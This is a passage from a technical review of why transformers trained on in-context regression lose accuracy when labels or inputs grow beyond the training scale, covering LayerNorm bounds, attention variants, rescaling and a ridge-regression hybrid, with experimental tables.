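where μ_W and σ_W are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of W. The prediction settles at one of two values, whatever the examples are. This explains why predictions converge, which the boundedness theorem alone does not. It also fits the ten-input network, whose boundary values differed by direction. Each direction of the query has its own column in the embedding matrix, and so its own pair of limits.

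If the readout is linear, this account predicts that the limits for opposite directions average to r·β + s, the same value for all ten coordinate axes. If the average differs between axes, something else also affects the limits.

### Bounded predictions as protection

A limit on the output can also protect against extreme predictions. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) gives the example of a robot arm whose controller sets voltages from camera images. If the images are brighter than any in training, an unbounded network might output a dangerously high voltage.

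Their theorems concern fully connected networks, which have no attention. They use neural tangent kernel theory, in which an infinitely wide network trained by gradient descent makes the same average prediction as a kernel method. The architecture determines the kernel. Without LayerNorm, the kernel grows with the size of the input, and some training sets lead to average predictions that grow without limit. With one LayerNorm anywhere in the network, the kernel of any input with itself stays below a constant, so the average prediction is bounded for every finite training set. The bound depends on the training data and the architecture.

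The guarantee depends on how training selects the weights. Ziomek and colleagues also prove that no single bound covers all weights that minimize the training loss, even in networks with LayerNorm. The theorem of Naim and colleagues applies regardless of how training selects the weights, and to networks of any width. However, it requires normalization directly before the readout, and its bound changes with the weights.

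Ziomek and colleagues tested finite networks with two hidden layers of 128 units. In one experiment, they trained on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square angstroms and tested on larger ones. The target was a measure of structural difference between proteins. They report R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the mean. On the larger proteins, networks scored 0.50 with LayerNorm and 0.31 without it. XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, scored 0.27. On new proteins within the training size range, all methods scored between 0.58 and 0.61.

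In a second experiment, networks estimated ages from photographs, using features from an existing image model. They were trained on images with four ethnicity labels and tested on images with a fifth, "Others". A network with LayerNorm before its first hidden layer had an R² of 0.47 on "Others" and 0.68 on the four training groups. Every version with LayerNorm did better on "Others" than the network without it.

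In both experiments, the new targets probably covered about the same range as the old ones. Human ages are bounded, unlike the outputs of a linear function, so a prediction within the usual range is rarely far off.

In one of Ziomek and colleagues' toy experiments, the training data lay on a straight line. The network without LayerNorm continued the line beyond the data, while the outputs of those with LayerNorm soon flattened. Ziomek and colleagues acknowledge that stable extrapolation need not be correct, and that continuing a linear trend is sometimes better.

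## What happens when the suspected parts are removed

If final normalization or softmax attention causes the failure, a network trained without that part should lose less accuracy on larger numbers. Naim and colleagues ran several such tests, mostly on linear functions of one input. They used the same training data and label-scaling test as in their main experiment, so the results may not apply to larger inputs or queries.

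On the first view, if normalization merely hides a sound regression algorithm, removing normalization should reveal that algorithm. The second view predicts little change, because the training data stay the same. The third view predicts that removing the right part will improve accuracy when the input scale changes.

### Final normalization

The table shows the MSE for several changes to the final normalization. The learned vector γ stretches the normalized vector before the readout.

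| Network | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 3 | σ = 5 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 4.3 | 27 |
| Final normalization deleted after training | 434 | 1,239 | 1,676 | 1,734 | 1,558 |
| Trained without final normalization | 0.0000044 | 0.025 | 0.63 | 5.1 | 36 |
| γ doubled after training | 0.73 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 17 |
| γ multiplied by 5 after training | 11 | 31 | 31 | 27 | 16 |
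| Trained with γ fixed at 2 | 0.000009 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 5.8 | 39 |
| Always answering zero | 0.44 | 1.8 | 4 | 11 | 44 |

Deleting the normalization after training raises the network's error even on familiar prompts, to about 1,000 times that of always answering zero. This is weak evidence about the cause of the original failure, because the readout learned to work with vectors of a standard size and now receives vectors of a different size. Language models can do without LayerNorm if their other weights are allowed to adjust. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) removed it step by step from GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion weights while continuing to train them.

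In the deletion test, the targets more than triple in size from σ = 3 to σ = 10, but the error stays near 1,650. The targets are much too small to account for an error that large, so it must come from the predictions, whose typical size stays at about 40. Predictions therefore stop growing with the labels even when no final normalization limits them. We would expect this if the LayerNorms inside the network limit how much the labels can contribute.

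Training a new network without final normalization is a fairer test. This network is twice as accurate as the standard one at σ = 1 and has almost the same error up to σ = 9. At σ = 10 its error is higher, 36 against 27, but the difference may be due to chance because only one network of each kind was trained. The failure therefore doesn't require final normalization, which rules out the simplest explanation for the third view.

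This test does not rule out the third view as a whole, because the new network keeps its internal LayerNorms, which are enough to bound its predictions when only the labels grow. A full test would require training a network without any LayerNorms.

The experiments with γ add less than they seem to, because multiplying γ after training simply stretches the output. Factors of 1.5, 2 and 5 give errors of 0.18, 0.73 and 11.2 at σ = 1. These are close to 0.72 × (factor − 1)², the error expected from multiplying one part of a correct prediction by the factor and leaving the rest unchanged. Stretching helps at σ = 10, where the predictions were too small, and hurts at σ = 1, where they were right.

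Training with a larger γ is also a weak test, because the model can cancel the change. A linear readout multiplies each normalized entry by γ and then by a learned weight, so halving the weights offsets a doubled γ. Starting with a large γ and letting training adjust it gave almost the same result, an MSE of 38 at σ = 10.

### Whether predictions grow with the labels

A large error can mean that predictions are too small or that they are wrong in some other way. To distinguish these cases, Naim and colleagues multiplied every label in prompts from the training distribution by α and measured the response ratio r(α). This ratio is 1 if predictions grow by the same factor as the labels and lower if they grow more slowly. The functions and inputs stay the same, so only the labels can change the ratio.

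Least squares and gradient descent from zero are scale-equivariant, so both have a ratio of exactly 1 for every α. GD++ also has this ratio, as does gradient descent with a different step size, more steps, or a stored matrix in place of the step size.

The trained transformers' ratios fell well below 1 as α increased, with or without final normalization. For comparison, a program that always finds the right answer but cuts it off at ±2, the largest output in training, would have a ratio of 0.95 at α = 2, 0.58 at α = 5 and 0.32 at α = 10.

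This is the most serious evidence against the first view, because no choice of step size can make gradient descent from zero fail this test. Starting from a nonzero guess doesn't help much, because the guess adds a fixed amount to the prediction, which matters less as the labels grow. The ratio would still level off, whereas with bounded predictions it must fall towards zero.

Normalized gradient descent could fail the test because its steps have a limited length. But larger labels would then cause much more difficulty than larger inputs, and Garg and colleagues measured the opposite.

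The result doesn't refute every version of the first view. The LayerNorms inside a transformer force the ratio towards zero for very large α, whatever the network has learned. The network could still approximate gradient descent on labels close to the training range, where its errors are small. Larger inputs are a separate test, and gradient descent with a fixed step size fails it too.

Third, some trained models do scale their predictions with the labels. Von Oswald and colleagues trained single linear-attention layers without normalization, and these followed gradient descent's error curve when the true weights were rescaled. The researchers also trained a 12-layer network with feed-forward steps and four heads of linear attention per layer, again without LayerNorm. It closely resembled GD++, so the resemblance isn't limited to single-layer models.

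Adding LayerNorm before a linear-attention layer made the layer less accurate than one step of gradient descent and less similar to it. Von Oswald and colleagues suggest that normalization destroys information about the size of the inputs and labels, but they speculate that it might also help networks cope with larger ones. Normalization didn't stop larger labels from reducing accuracy in the full transformers of Naim and colleagues.

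The two groups used different tasks and prompt formats, so we can't attribute the difference between their results to LayerNorm alone. Training the 12-layer linear-attention network on the polynomial task, once with internal LayerNorms and once without, would show whether LayerNorm explains it. But the network might need a softmax layer at the start to combine each input with its label.

### Replacing softmax attention

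Naim and colleagues also tried to stop attention from concentrating on a few positions. One method divides the attention scores by a temperature T before the softmax. T = 1 changes nothing, and larger values make the attention weights more equal. The researchers applied this change to a trained network and also trained a new network with it from the start.

They also trained new networks with linear attention and with three other replacements for softmax:

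- Sparsemax produces weights that sum to 1 but can set many of them to exactly zero.
- Entmax is a family of functions that includes softmax and sparsemax. The version tested lies between the two.
- CosFormer replaces the exponential with a linear function modulated by a cosine.

The table gives the MSE for linear functions. The last row is for a much smaller network, with two attention layers of eight heads and no feed-forward steps.

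| Attention | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 3 | σ = 5 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard softmax | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 4.3 | 27 |
| T = 2, after training | 0.0002 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 4.2 | 30 |
| T = 20, after training | 0.15 | 0.74 | 2.1 | 7.3 | 37 |
| T = 1,000,000, after training | 0.27 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 8.9 | 41 |
| Temperature softmax, retrained | 0.000007 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 4.8 | 30 |
| Linear attention, retrained | 0.000009 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 3.5 | 30 |
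| Sparsemax, retrained | 0.0001 | 0.06 | 0.68 | 4.6 | 33 |
| Entmax, retrained | 0.000004 | 0.07 | 0.76 | 4.3 | 28 |
| CosFormer, retrained | 0.000007 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 5.6 | 38 |
| Two attention layers only | below 0.005 | 0.03 | 0.83 | 6.3 | 39 |

Flattening the attention of a trained network makes it less accurate on familiar prompts and doesn't help on unfamiliar ones. This holds for polynomials of degree 1 to 6. None of the retrained networks does much better than the standard one, so replacing softmax is not enough to prevent the failure.

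This counts against attention concentration as the main cause, but Naim and colleagues measured the concentration only under query scaling. If attention isn't unusually concentrated when only the labels grow, flattening it could not have helped in that case. Raising the temperature on prompts with large queries would test their explanation better.

Sparsemax and entmax can give positions zero weight, so they may concentrate attention further, and their failure is unsurprising. The result for linear attention is more informative because its weights don't have to sum to a fixed total. The linear-attention network has the lowest error of the retrained networks from σ = 2 to σ = 5, but by σ = 10 its error is as large as the others'. Unlike the linear-attention layers of von Oswald and colleagues, this network is otherwise a standard transformer with LayerNorm, so its predictions need not scale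 with the labels.

The small attention-only network also loses accuracy, so feed-forward steps are not necessary for the failure. With polynomials of degree 2 and 3, its errors at σ = 10 are 45 and 46, compared with about 51 and 56 for always answering zero. It also has only two layers, so its slightly larger errors could come from having fewer layers.

The close similarity of the errors at σ = 10 is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. No predictor whose outputs stay between −2 and 2 can have an MSE below 26 at that scale, and always predicting zero gives 44. Any network whose outputs stay near the training range, for whatever reason, will therefore probably have an MSE in this narrow band. If each design had been trained several times, the results at σ = 2 and σ = 3 would be more useful than those at σ = 10 for finding differences between the networks.

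### A case where temperature does help

Temperature has a different effect when the inputs grow. Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*, study one attention layer with a simplified softmax that keeps the weights normalized but is easier to analyse. For linear functions its prediction is roughly proportional to

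(1/T) Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·x_query)

Multiplying all inputs by c makes the layer's output c³ times as large, as it would with a gradient step, while the correct answer grows only by a factor of c. If the layer is accurate at T = 1, setting T = c² removes the extra factor of c², just as dividing the step size by c² would.

Demir and Doğan derive the best temperature for prompts of any length. If the training inputs and weights have variance 1, it is approximately

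T = a + (1/l)(s²/b + ad)

where a is the new variance of the inputs (c² under input scaling), b is the variance of the weights, s² is the variance of the noise in the labels, d is the number of coordinates and l is the length of the prompt. For long prompts T approaches a. In their simulations, this temperature brought the layer back close to the best possible ridge regression after a change in the inputs' covariance.

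They then tried adjusting the temperature in Garg and colleagues' trained 12-layer network, using inputs with variance 3, or about 1.7 times the training scale. At the standard temperature, adding examples did not always reduce the error and sometimes increased it. Adjusting the temperature lessened this problem and made the network more accurate.

This result favours the first view, because one constant that acts like a step size accounts for part of the failure on larger inputs. It doesn't exclude the third view, because a higher temperature also brings the attention scores back towards their training size, which would help if excessive concentration were the problem.

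The formula also helps explain why adjusting the temperature didn't help with larger labels. When the labels contain no noise, b drops out of the formula, so the best temperature doesn't depend on the size of the weights. In this simplified layer, larger weights cause no relative error, so the failure on larger labels must come from something the layer lacks, such as the LayerNorms and feed-forward steps of a full transformer.

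### SSA, a slower alternative to softmax

In *SSA*, published at the ACL computational linguistics conference in July 2026, Naim, Bhar, Bolte and Asher report an improvement from changing attention. They had noticed that one very large number in a prompt can make the other predictions inaccurate. For f(x) = x, a network that had just seen an example at 100 predicted −0.28 for an input of −1.09, and later 2.15 for 0.78.

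The effect is smaller on average unless the first input is extreme. When that input came from a normal distribution with standard deviation 10 instead of 1, the MSE was 0.05. At a standard deviation of 100, it was 2.2, slightly worse than always answering zero. Such an example does not harm least squares when the data have no noise.

SSA stands for scaled signed averaging. It replaces the exponential in softmax with

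f(z) = (1 + bz)ⁿ if z ≥ 0,  f(z) = (1 + b|z|)⁻ⁿ if z < 0

and then divides by the sum, so that the weights still add up to 1. Training chooses b > 0 and n ≥ 1, which adds 192 numbers to a network with 12 layers and 8 heads. If b = 1/n and n becomes very large, f approaches the exponential for positive scores.

For moderate n, f grows much more slowly. With b = 1 and n = 2, scores of 1 and 2 receive weights of 0.31 and 0.69, close to softmax's 0.27 and 0.73. Tripling the scores changes the SSA weights only to 0.25 and 0.75, while softmax gives 0.05 and 0.95. Multiplying both scores by a larger factor never pushes the SSA weights past 0.2 and 0.8. If only one score grows, the other positions eventually lose their weight, but far more slowly than under softmax.

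*SSA* reports that its network, after training on normal data, had substantially lower errors on linear functions with enlarged coefficients. It plots this gain as curves but gives no numerical errors for the SSA network. The network also stayed accurate over a wider range of scales on a second task, judging whether every number in a list is positive.

Training a language model of 114 million weights with SSA instead of softmax lowered its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 21.9 to 19.7 on text like that used in training and from 24.6 to 22.1 on Wikipedia. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, rose from 29 to 54 percent. But the softmax model was close to guessing on this and several other tests, so the large gains partly reflect a weak baseline. In a smaller model trained on speech to children, SSA with n = 1.5 improved 11 of 12 grammar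 scores.

These findings are compatible with those of Naim and colleagues, who found that other attention variants failed but did not test SSA. A network can become more accurate at larger scales and still depend heavily on the training distribution. SSA weights still add up to 1, so in a network with internal LayerNorms, predictions remain bounded as the labels grow. *SSA* reports continued difficulties when the inputs and the functions both move far from the training distribution.

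These comparisons may also be an unreliable way to rank attention functions. In *SSA*, the softmax network had an MSE of 0.006 at σ = 3 and 45 at σ = 10. The existing alternatives, including linear attention and several temperatures, had errors of 0.26 to 0.81 at σ = 3 and 60 to 104 at σ = 10. But an earlier softmax network trained by Naim, Fouilhé and Asher, with the same number of layers and heads and the same kind of data, had errors of about 0.3 and 73.5. The two softmax networks differed from each other about as much as the one in *SSA* differed from the alternatives. Repeated training runs with SSA and with softmax would show how much of SSA's advantage is due to the function itself.

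### A network with neither attention nor normalization

The most radical removal abandons the transformer altogether. Naim and colleagues trained a set regressor, which turns each example into a vector, averages the vectors and predicts from the average and the query:

r = (1/k) Σⱼ φ(xⱼ, yⱼ),  ŷ = ρ(x_query, r)

Both φ and ρ are feed-forward networks with four layers and a width of 256. The design has no attention, position vectors or normalization, and its output does not depend on the order of the examples.

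| Network | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 3 | σ = 5 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 4.3 | 27 |
| Set regressor | 0.00007 | 0.26 | 2.3 | 7.8 | 42 |

The set regressor is accurate on familiar prompts but loses accuracy even faster than the transformer. At σ = 10 it is barely better than always predicting zero. A network can therefore fail in this way without attention or normalization.

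This wasn't inevitable, since the design could in principle carry out least squares. To fit a line, φ only needs to output x, y, x² and xy. Their averages determine the slope:

slope = (mean of xy − mean of x × mean of y) / (mean of x² − (mean of x)²)

The second network, ρ, would then have to compute this ratio and the intercept. If the labels grow by a factor of α, two of the four averages grow by the same factor, and so should the prediction. But ordinary feed-forward layers only approximate multiplication and division, and training penalizes errors only on averages that occur in the training data, so the approximation can be wrong outside that range.

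This explanation belongs to the second view, and the result makes the training data a more likely cause. Two very different designs were trained on the same kind of data and both failed at larger scales, even though the set regressor has neither of the parts that cause the failure according to the third view.

The shift is only partial, because similar errors can have different causes. The transformer's predictions flatten near the training range, and its LayerNorms help to explain why. The set regressor has no comparable component, and with common activation functions such as ReLU its output has no fixed limit, so its predictions might keep growing but at the wrong rate. Plotting its predictions for single functions, like the plots used to find the transformer's boundary values, would show whether it fails in the same way.

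The architecture also affects how quickly accuracy declines. At σ = 2, the set regressor's error is more than six times the transformer's. A hybrid network that computes its final answer by ridge regression stays accurate at larger label scales after training on the same range of coefficients, so training on that range doesn't make failure inevitable.

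## Whether wider training, rescaling the data or a built-in rule removes the failure

Removing parts of the transformer did not restore its accuracy on larger labels. Researchers have also tried adding more varied training data, a rescaling step around the network, or a regression rule inside it.

### Training on a wider range

Naim and colleagues trained four networks on functions f(x) = ax + b, drawing inputs and coefficients uniformly between −R and R, with R equal to 1, 5, 10 or 100. They tested all four on inputs between −1 and 1 and coefficients between −σ and σ. The table shows the MSE, and its last column gives the mean squared target during training, R⁴/9 + R²/3.

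| Training range | σ = 1 | σ = 3 | σ = 5 | σ = 7 | σ = 10 | Mean squared training target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.000009 | 0.62 | 4.3 | 10.4 | 27 | 0.44 |
| −5 to 5 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 1.61 | 78 |
| −10 to 10 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 1,144 |
| −100 to 100 | 2,218 | 2,494 | 2,472 | 2,318 | 2,093 | 11 million |
| Always answering zero | 0.44 | 4 | 11 | 22 | 44 | |

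The networks trained up to 5 and 10 are much more accurate than the standard network when the coefficients are large. At σ = 10, their NMSEs are about 0.04 and 0.01, compared with 0.65 for the standard network. But they are less accurate on small functions. At σ = 1, a typical error is 0.5 percent of a typical target for the standard network, 15 percent for the network trained up to 5, and 54 percent for the one trained up to 10. The network trained up to 100 is useless at every scale in the table.

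The network trained up to 100 fails less badly than its squared error of about 2,200 suggests, because that error is 0.02 percent of the mean squared target it was trained on. The ratio is 0.01 percent for the networks trained up to 5 and 10, and 0.002 percent for the standard one. The three wider networks are therefore about equally precise relative to their own training data, and their errors look so different because the test numbers are so small. Naim and colleagues don't treat the result for R = 100 as evidence of an architectural limit either.

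The test prompts also differ from the training prompts more than their ranges suggest. Training inputs drawn from between −10 and 10 include some between −1 and 1, but the chance that all 40 example inputs in a training prompt fall in that interval is 1 in 10⁴⁰. For networks trained on the wider range, the test therefore shrinks the inputs as well as changing the coefficients, and Garg and colleagues found that shrinking the inputs greatly reduces accuracy. Training with coefficients up to 10 and inputs still between −1 and 1 would show how much of the lost accuracy comes from each change.

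Training on a wider range of coefficients seems to move the failure to larger coefficients without removing it. Only one of the networks trained this way was tested on coefficients outside its training range. It was trained up to σ = 5 and tested outside that range from σ = 6 onwards. Its NMSE rises from 0.003 at σ = 5 to 0.04 at σ = 10. The standard network has an NMSE of 0.02 when its coefficients are also twice as large as in training.

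Neither an overall limit on the output nor label embeddings outside their usual range can explain this rise in error. With inputs between −1 and 1 and coefficients up to 10, no output exceeds 20, and this network saw outputs of up to 30 in training, so neither the labels nor the correct answers are too large for it. The steepness of the functions is new to the network, however, which fits the second view.

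Other changes to training helped less. Naim and colleagues found that accuracy on familiar prompts eventually stopped improving with longer training, although they did not repeat the label-scaling test during training. To give the training data more structure, they trained one network on constant functions and lines through the origin separately, and another on functions with a few fixed ratios of slope to intercept. Both were less accurate than the standard network even at σ = 1, with MSEs of 0.11 and 0.01, and at σ = 10 they did about as badly as always answering zero. Training on several polynomial degrees in turn changed the errors but did not prevent the failure, and the networks partly forgot the earlier degrees.

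### Giving each prompt its own scale

Uniform draws rarely produce functions with small coefficients. If the coefficients lie between −10 and 10, only 1 percent of lines have both between −1 and 1. Drawing a separate scale for each prompt on a logarithmic grid would make scales from 0.1 to 1 as common as scales from 1 to 10. No published study of in-context regression seems to have trained a transformer this way.

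Sampling alone would probably not be enough, because squared error gives prompts with large labels more influence. If two prompts have the same relative error but one has labels ten times as large, the larger one contributes a hundred times as much to the loss. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (Stepka, Potosnak and colleagues, 2026) studies this effect in forecasting. Many forecasting models divide each series by some measure of its size, b, before the network sees it, and multiply the forecast by b afterwards. If training measures the squared error after that multiplication, the gradient from each series contains a factor of b². Measuring the error before the multiplication removes this factor.

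Stepka and colleagues trained a small two-layer transformer on three kinds of wave whose sizes were roughly in the ratio 1:3:10. They always rescaled the inputs, so all three kinds had about the same size when they reached the network. The network learned the largest waves 50 times faster than the smallest when the loss was computed in the original units, but learned all three at a similar pace when it was computed on the rescaled values. They then trained four larger forecasting architectures with each loss. Computing the loss on rescaled values lowered the error in all 24 comparisons, by about a fifth on average.

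The same weighting probably explains part of the accuracy lost with wider training. For the network trained on scales up to 10, predicting small functions accurately reduced the training loss very little. Dividing each prompt's loss by its mean squared label would remove this bias and would be easy to add to the experiment with random scales.

Evidence from other tasks suggests that training on several scales can work. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* trained a two-layer transformer to recognize objects from sets of points in space, using enlarged and shrunken copies of each object. A few copies were enough for the network to ignore size, and it also did well on objects rescaled by larger amounts than any in training. So did DeepSets, which has a similar design to the set regressor described earlier. The set regressor failed on larger labels after training at one scale,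 but the DeepSets result shows that a network apparently doesn't need attention or normalization to handle changes of scale if its training includes several scales, at least for recognizing shapes.

Regression is harder because the network must restore the scale in its answer instead of discarding it. The paper reports that the mechanisms behind learned invariance can also be building blocks for equivariance, but its experiments did not include in-context regression.

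*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Use the Scale They Are Given* (2026) trains directly for equivariance. The models answer questions about physical sizes in images, given a reference scale. The method repeats each question with the reference multiplied by several factors, spaced evenly around 1 on a logarithmic grid. It divides each answer by its reference, takes the median of these ratios, and fine-tunes the model to give answers whose ratio to the reference equals that median at every scale. This requires no correct answers, but nothing in the training checks whether the median is correct, so the model can become consistent and still be wrong.

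### Dividing the labels by their own size

Rescaling each prompt before the network reads it guarantees scale equivariance without any special training. Let s(y) be a measure of the size of the example labels that grows in proportion to them, such as their largest absolute value. Divide the labels by s(y), let the network f predict, and multiply the result by s(y):

g(X, y, x_query) = s(y) · f(X, y/s(y), x_query)

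If all labels grow by a factor α, then s(αy) = α·s(y), and so

g(X, αy, x_query) = α·s(y) · f(X, αy/(α·s(y)), x_query) = α · g(X, y, x_query)

The α cancels in the input to f, so f receives the same numbers as before. In the earlier example with f(x) = 2x, the labels −2, 2 and 4 become −0.5, 0.5 and 1 after division by 4. The tripled labels −6, 6 and 12 become the same three numbers after division by 12, so only the final multiplication differs.

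The proof uses nothing about f. An untrained network with random weights would pass the test r(α) = 1 just as well, so passing it no longer says anything about what the network has learned. (Labels that are all zero need separate treatment, and a small constant added to s to avoid dividing by zero makes the equivariance approximate.)

Naim and colleagues tried this on the degree-1 task. They report that it improved accuracy far outside the training range but reduced it in and near that range. At σ = 1 the MSE was 0.10, over 10,000 times that of the standard network. The method is scale-equivariant, so its MSE must grow as σ², like that of the kernel methods, which gives the second row of this table.

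| | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 3 | σ = 4 | σ = 5 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, measured MSE | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 1.95 | 4.3 | 27 |
| Normalized labels, MSE expected from 0.10 at σ = 1 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 10 |

By this calculation, normalization starts to help between σ = 3 and σ = 4. It removes the sharp rise in relative error, but the model also loses precision. The NMSE is about 0.23 at every scale, so a typical error is almost half the size of a typical target.

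The cause of the lost precision is less clear, because Naim and colleagues don't say which measure of size they used or whether they retrained the network on normalized prompts. If they did not retrain it, the choice of measure matters a lot. Dividing by the root mean square of the labels would give 41 percent of the training functions a slope beyond ±1, though never beyond ±1.73. The standard network loses much less precision than this on functions with coefficients up to 2, so the steeper slopes can't explain the whole loss. Dividing by the standard deviation without subtracting the mean would be far more disruptive, turning f(x) = 0.9 + 0.1x into roughly 15.6 + 1.7x, which is well outside the training range. Dividing by the largest label would keep both coefficients within or close to the training range once the prompt is long.

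Naim and colleagues conclude that the size of the labels contributes to the failure, but that unfamiliar label embeddings can't be the only cause. They are probably right, but this test gives little support for their conclusion, because normalization may itself have created unfamiliar prompts. The network trained up to 5 is better evidence, since it lost accuracy on steep functions even though the labels stayed within their usual range. To find out how much of the lost precision is avoidable, a network could be trained from the start on labels divided by their largest value, with the loss measured on the divided labels.

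Inputs can be rescaled too. For a line through the origin, dividing the inputs and the labels each by their own size gives the same prompt whether or not the inputs were scaled. This doesn't work exactly for curved functions. For example, tripling the inputs of f(x) = x + x² triples the linear part but multiplies the quadratic part by nine. Rescaling brings the numbers back to their usual size, but the network has to fit a more curved function. If training included a wide mix of shapes, the extra curvature may not matter much.

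Some networks may learn a form of input rescaling without a built-in rule, by using LayerNorm to divide by the variance of the inputs. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* found signs of this in two training runs. The network from one of these runs also predicted more accurately, but two runs are too few to establish a link.

### Scale in forecasting models

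Rescaling is standard in models used for real forecasts, because data such as sales figures and river levels come in many different units. Chronos, a family of forecasting transformers from Amazon, reads the history of a series and predicts its continuation without new training. According to *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (2025), the original version divides the series by its mean absolute value s, then assigns each scaled value to one of B bins, which serve as the model's vocabulary.

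With the default settings, forecasts can't go beyond about ±15s, where s is the mean absolute value of the series. This limit is like the boundary values of the regression networks, except that it scales with the data. A series with a mean absolute value of 100 has limits near ±1,500, and multiplying the series by ten multiplies the limits by ten.

The bins are 30s/(B − 1) apart, so precision also depends on s. If a series stays near 1,000 and moves up and down by 1, 4,000 bins would be spaced 7.5 apart, and the movement can vanish. The measure of size is unsuitable here because it reflects the level of the series rather than its variation.

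The newer model avoids this problem. In *Chronos-2*, Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026) normalize every series using statistics from its own history. An earlier report on the model, *Chronos-2* (2025), describes two steps. The model first standardizes the series by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, then applies the function sinh⁻¹. This function is close to a straight line for small values and grows like a logarithm for large ones, so values of 1, 10 and 100 standard deviations become 0.9, 3.0 and 5.3. An extreme value therefore stays within a range the network can handle, and the inverse function turns a modest output back into a large forecast. However, it also turns small output errors into large ones when the forecast is extreme. An output error of 0.1 changes such a forecast by about 10 percent.

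Chronos-2 has only 120 million weights, yet Ansari and colleagues report that it was more accurate on average than every other method they tested on a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks. So a model can be accurate when rescaling is part of its training. But models differ in the units used for the training loss. Stepka and colleagues surveyed 24 forecasting models and could determine the units for 21. Fourteen use the original units, which gives more weight to series with large values, and seven, including Chronos-2, use the rescaled values.

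### What rescaling can't fix

Dividing the labels by their size removes the information about how large they were. In the earlier example, the single label f(0.5) = 1.2 was enough to narrow down the slope. After division by its own size, a single positive label is always 1, whether it was 1.2 or 0.001, so it can no longer do this. The loss matters most for short prompts and noisy labels. If the noise always has the same size, small labels are less reliable than large ones, but after rescaling they all look equally reliable at first. Once noise-free examples determine the function, the absolute size adds no information. Giving the network s as an extra input restores the lost information, but the original problem returns when s is unlike the values used in training.

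Rescaling also doesn't help when the query lies far outside the examples. If the example inputs lie between −1 and 1 and the query is 10, dividing everything by a common factor leaves the query ten times as far from zero as the furthest example. Including the query when choosing the factor brings it into the usual range, but squeezes the examples into a tenth of that range.

*From Tables to Time* (2025) reports this kind of problem in a deployed model. It uses version 2 of TabPFN, the transformer for small tables, to forecast time series. The forecasts stay within or close to the observed range even when a trend should carry future values beyond it. The paper attributes this to the training procedure, which splits each synthetic table at random into examples and queries. Since both halves come from the same distribution, a query's answer usually lies between the smallest and largest labels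 among the examples, so the network is rarely trained to predict values outside that range. This explanation applies the second view within a single prompt, and training on tables split by the size of the target would test it.

More examples don't solve the problem either. *TabularMath* (2026) tests models on 100 families of tables based on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. One test uses randomly selected rows as queries, and the other uses rows whose targets lie outside the range of the examples. With more example rows, TabPFN v2.5's share of exactly correct answers rose from 16 to 62 percent on the random rows, but only from 3 to 8 percent on the out-of-range rows.

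Exact answers are a strict standard, and the model's predictions do follow the general direction of these targets. Its R² on them was 0.76 at a middle table size, where version 2 scored −1.34, worse than always predicting the mean. This difference shows that the weakness isn't a fixed property of in-context prediction. Still, a simple log-linear formula fitted to the same rows got 22 percent of the out-of-range answers exactly right, against 25 percent on random rows. Its accuracy drops only slightly because its form often matches the problem.

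### A regression rule inside the network

Naim and colleagues built such a rule into a transformer. In their hybrid, a 12-layer transformer reads only the inputs and turns each one into 16 numbers, called features, and a constant serves as a 17th. Ridge regression with λ = 0.001 then fits one weight per feature to the earlier examples and predicts the query's label. Training adjusts only the transformer, because the regression formula is fixed. The labels enter only in the regression step, so the hybrid is scale-equivariant by construction. Like the other networks on this task, it was trained on coefficients between −1 and 1.

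| | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 3 | σ = 5 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer, MSE | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 4.3 | 27 |
| Hybrid, MSE | 0.0007 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Hybrid, NMSE | 0.0016 | 0.0017 | 0.0018 | 0.0018 | 0.0018 |
| Kernel ridge with polynomial kernel, MSE | 0.000022 | 0.000094 | 0.00021 | 0.00067 | 0.0023 |

A typical error is about 4 percent of a typical target at every scale. The algebra guarantees that this figure stays constant, so only its size is informative. Label normalization also kept the relative error constant, but at almost half the target. The hybrid shows that a network can avoid the failure on larger labels and keep most of its accuracy without training on larger coefficients.

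At the training scale, though, the hybrid's MSE is about 80 times that of the standard transformer, and the polynomial kernel from the earlier comparison does better than the hybrid at every σ. One likely reason is that the hybrid must fit 17 weights, sometimes from only two or three examples, while a line has just two unknown coefficients. Learned features make more sense when nobody knows the right ones in advance. Naim and colleagues point out that in many real applications the right fitting rule is also unknown, so there is no obvious rule to build in.

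The experiment did not test input scaling. Naim and colleagues changed only the coefficients, so the transformer inside the hybrid always received inputs between −1 and 1, as in training. If the inputs tripled, it would have to produce features for inputs outside that range. The regression step would fit new weights to those features, which might be enough if the features still differed from one input to another. A distant query would be harder to handle. If normalization limits the size of the features, it also limits the prediction for a given set of examples, and the hybrid would have a boundary value like the standard network's. Running the trained hybrid on tripled inputs and on tripled queries would test both cases.

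### Networks that preserve scale throughout

A more general approach is to make every operation in a network preserve positive scale factors, so that multiplying the network's input by a positive number c multiplies its output by c. *Learning Affine-Equivariant Proximal Operators* (2026) describes a simple way to do this in networks that alternate linear maps with an activation function, by removing all bias terms and using an activation, such as ReLU, that preserves these factors.

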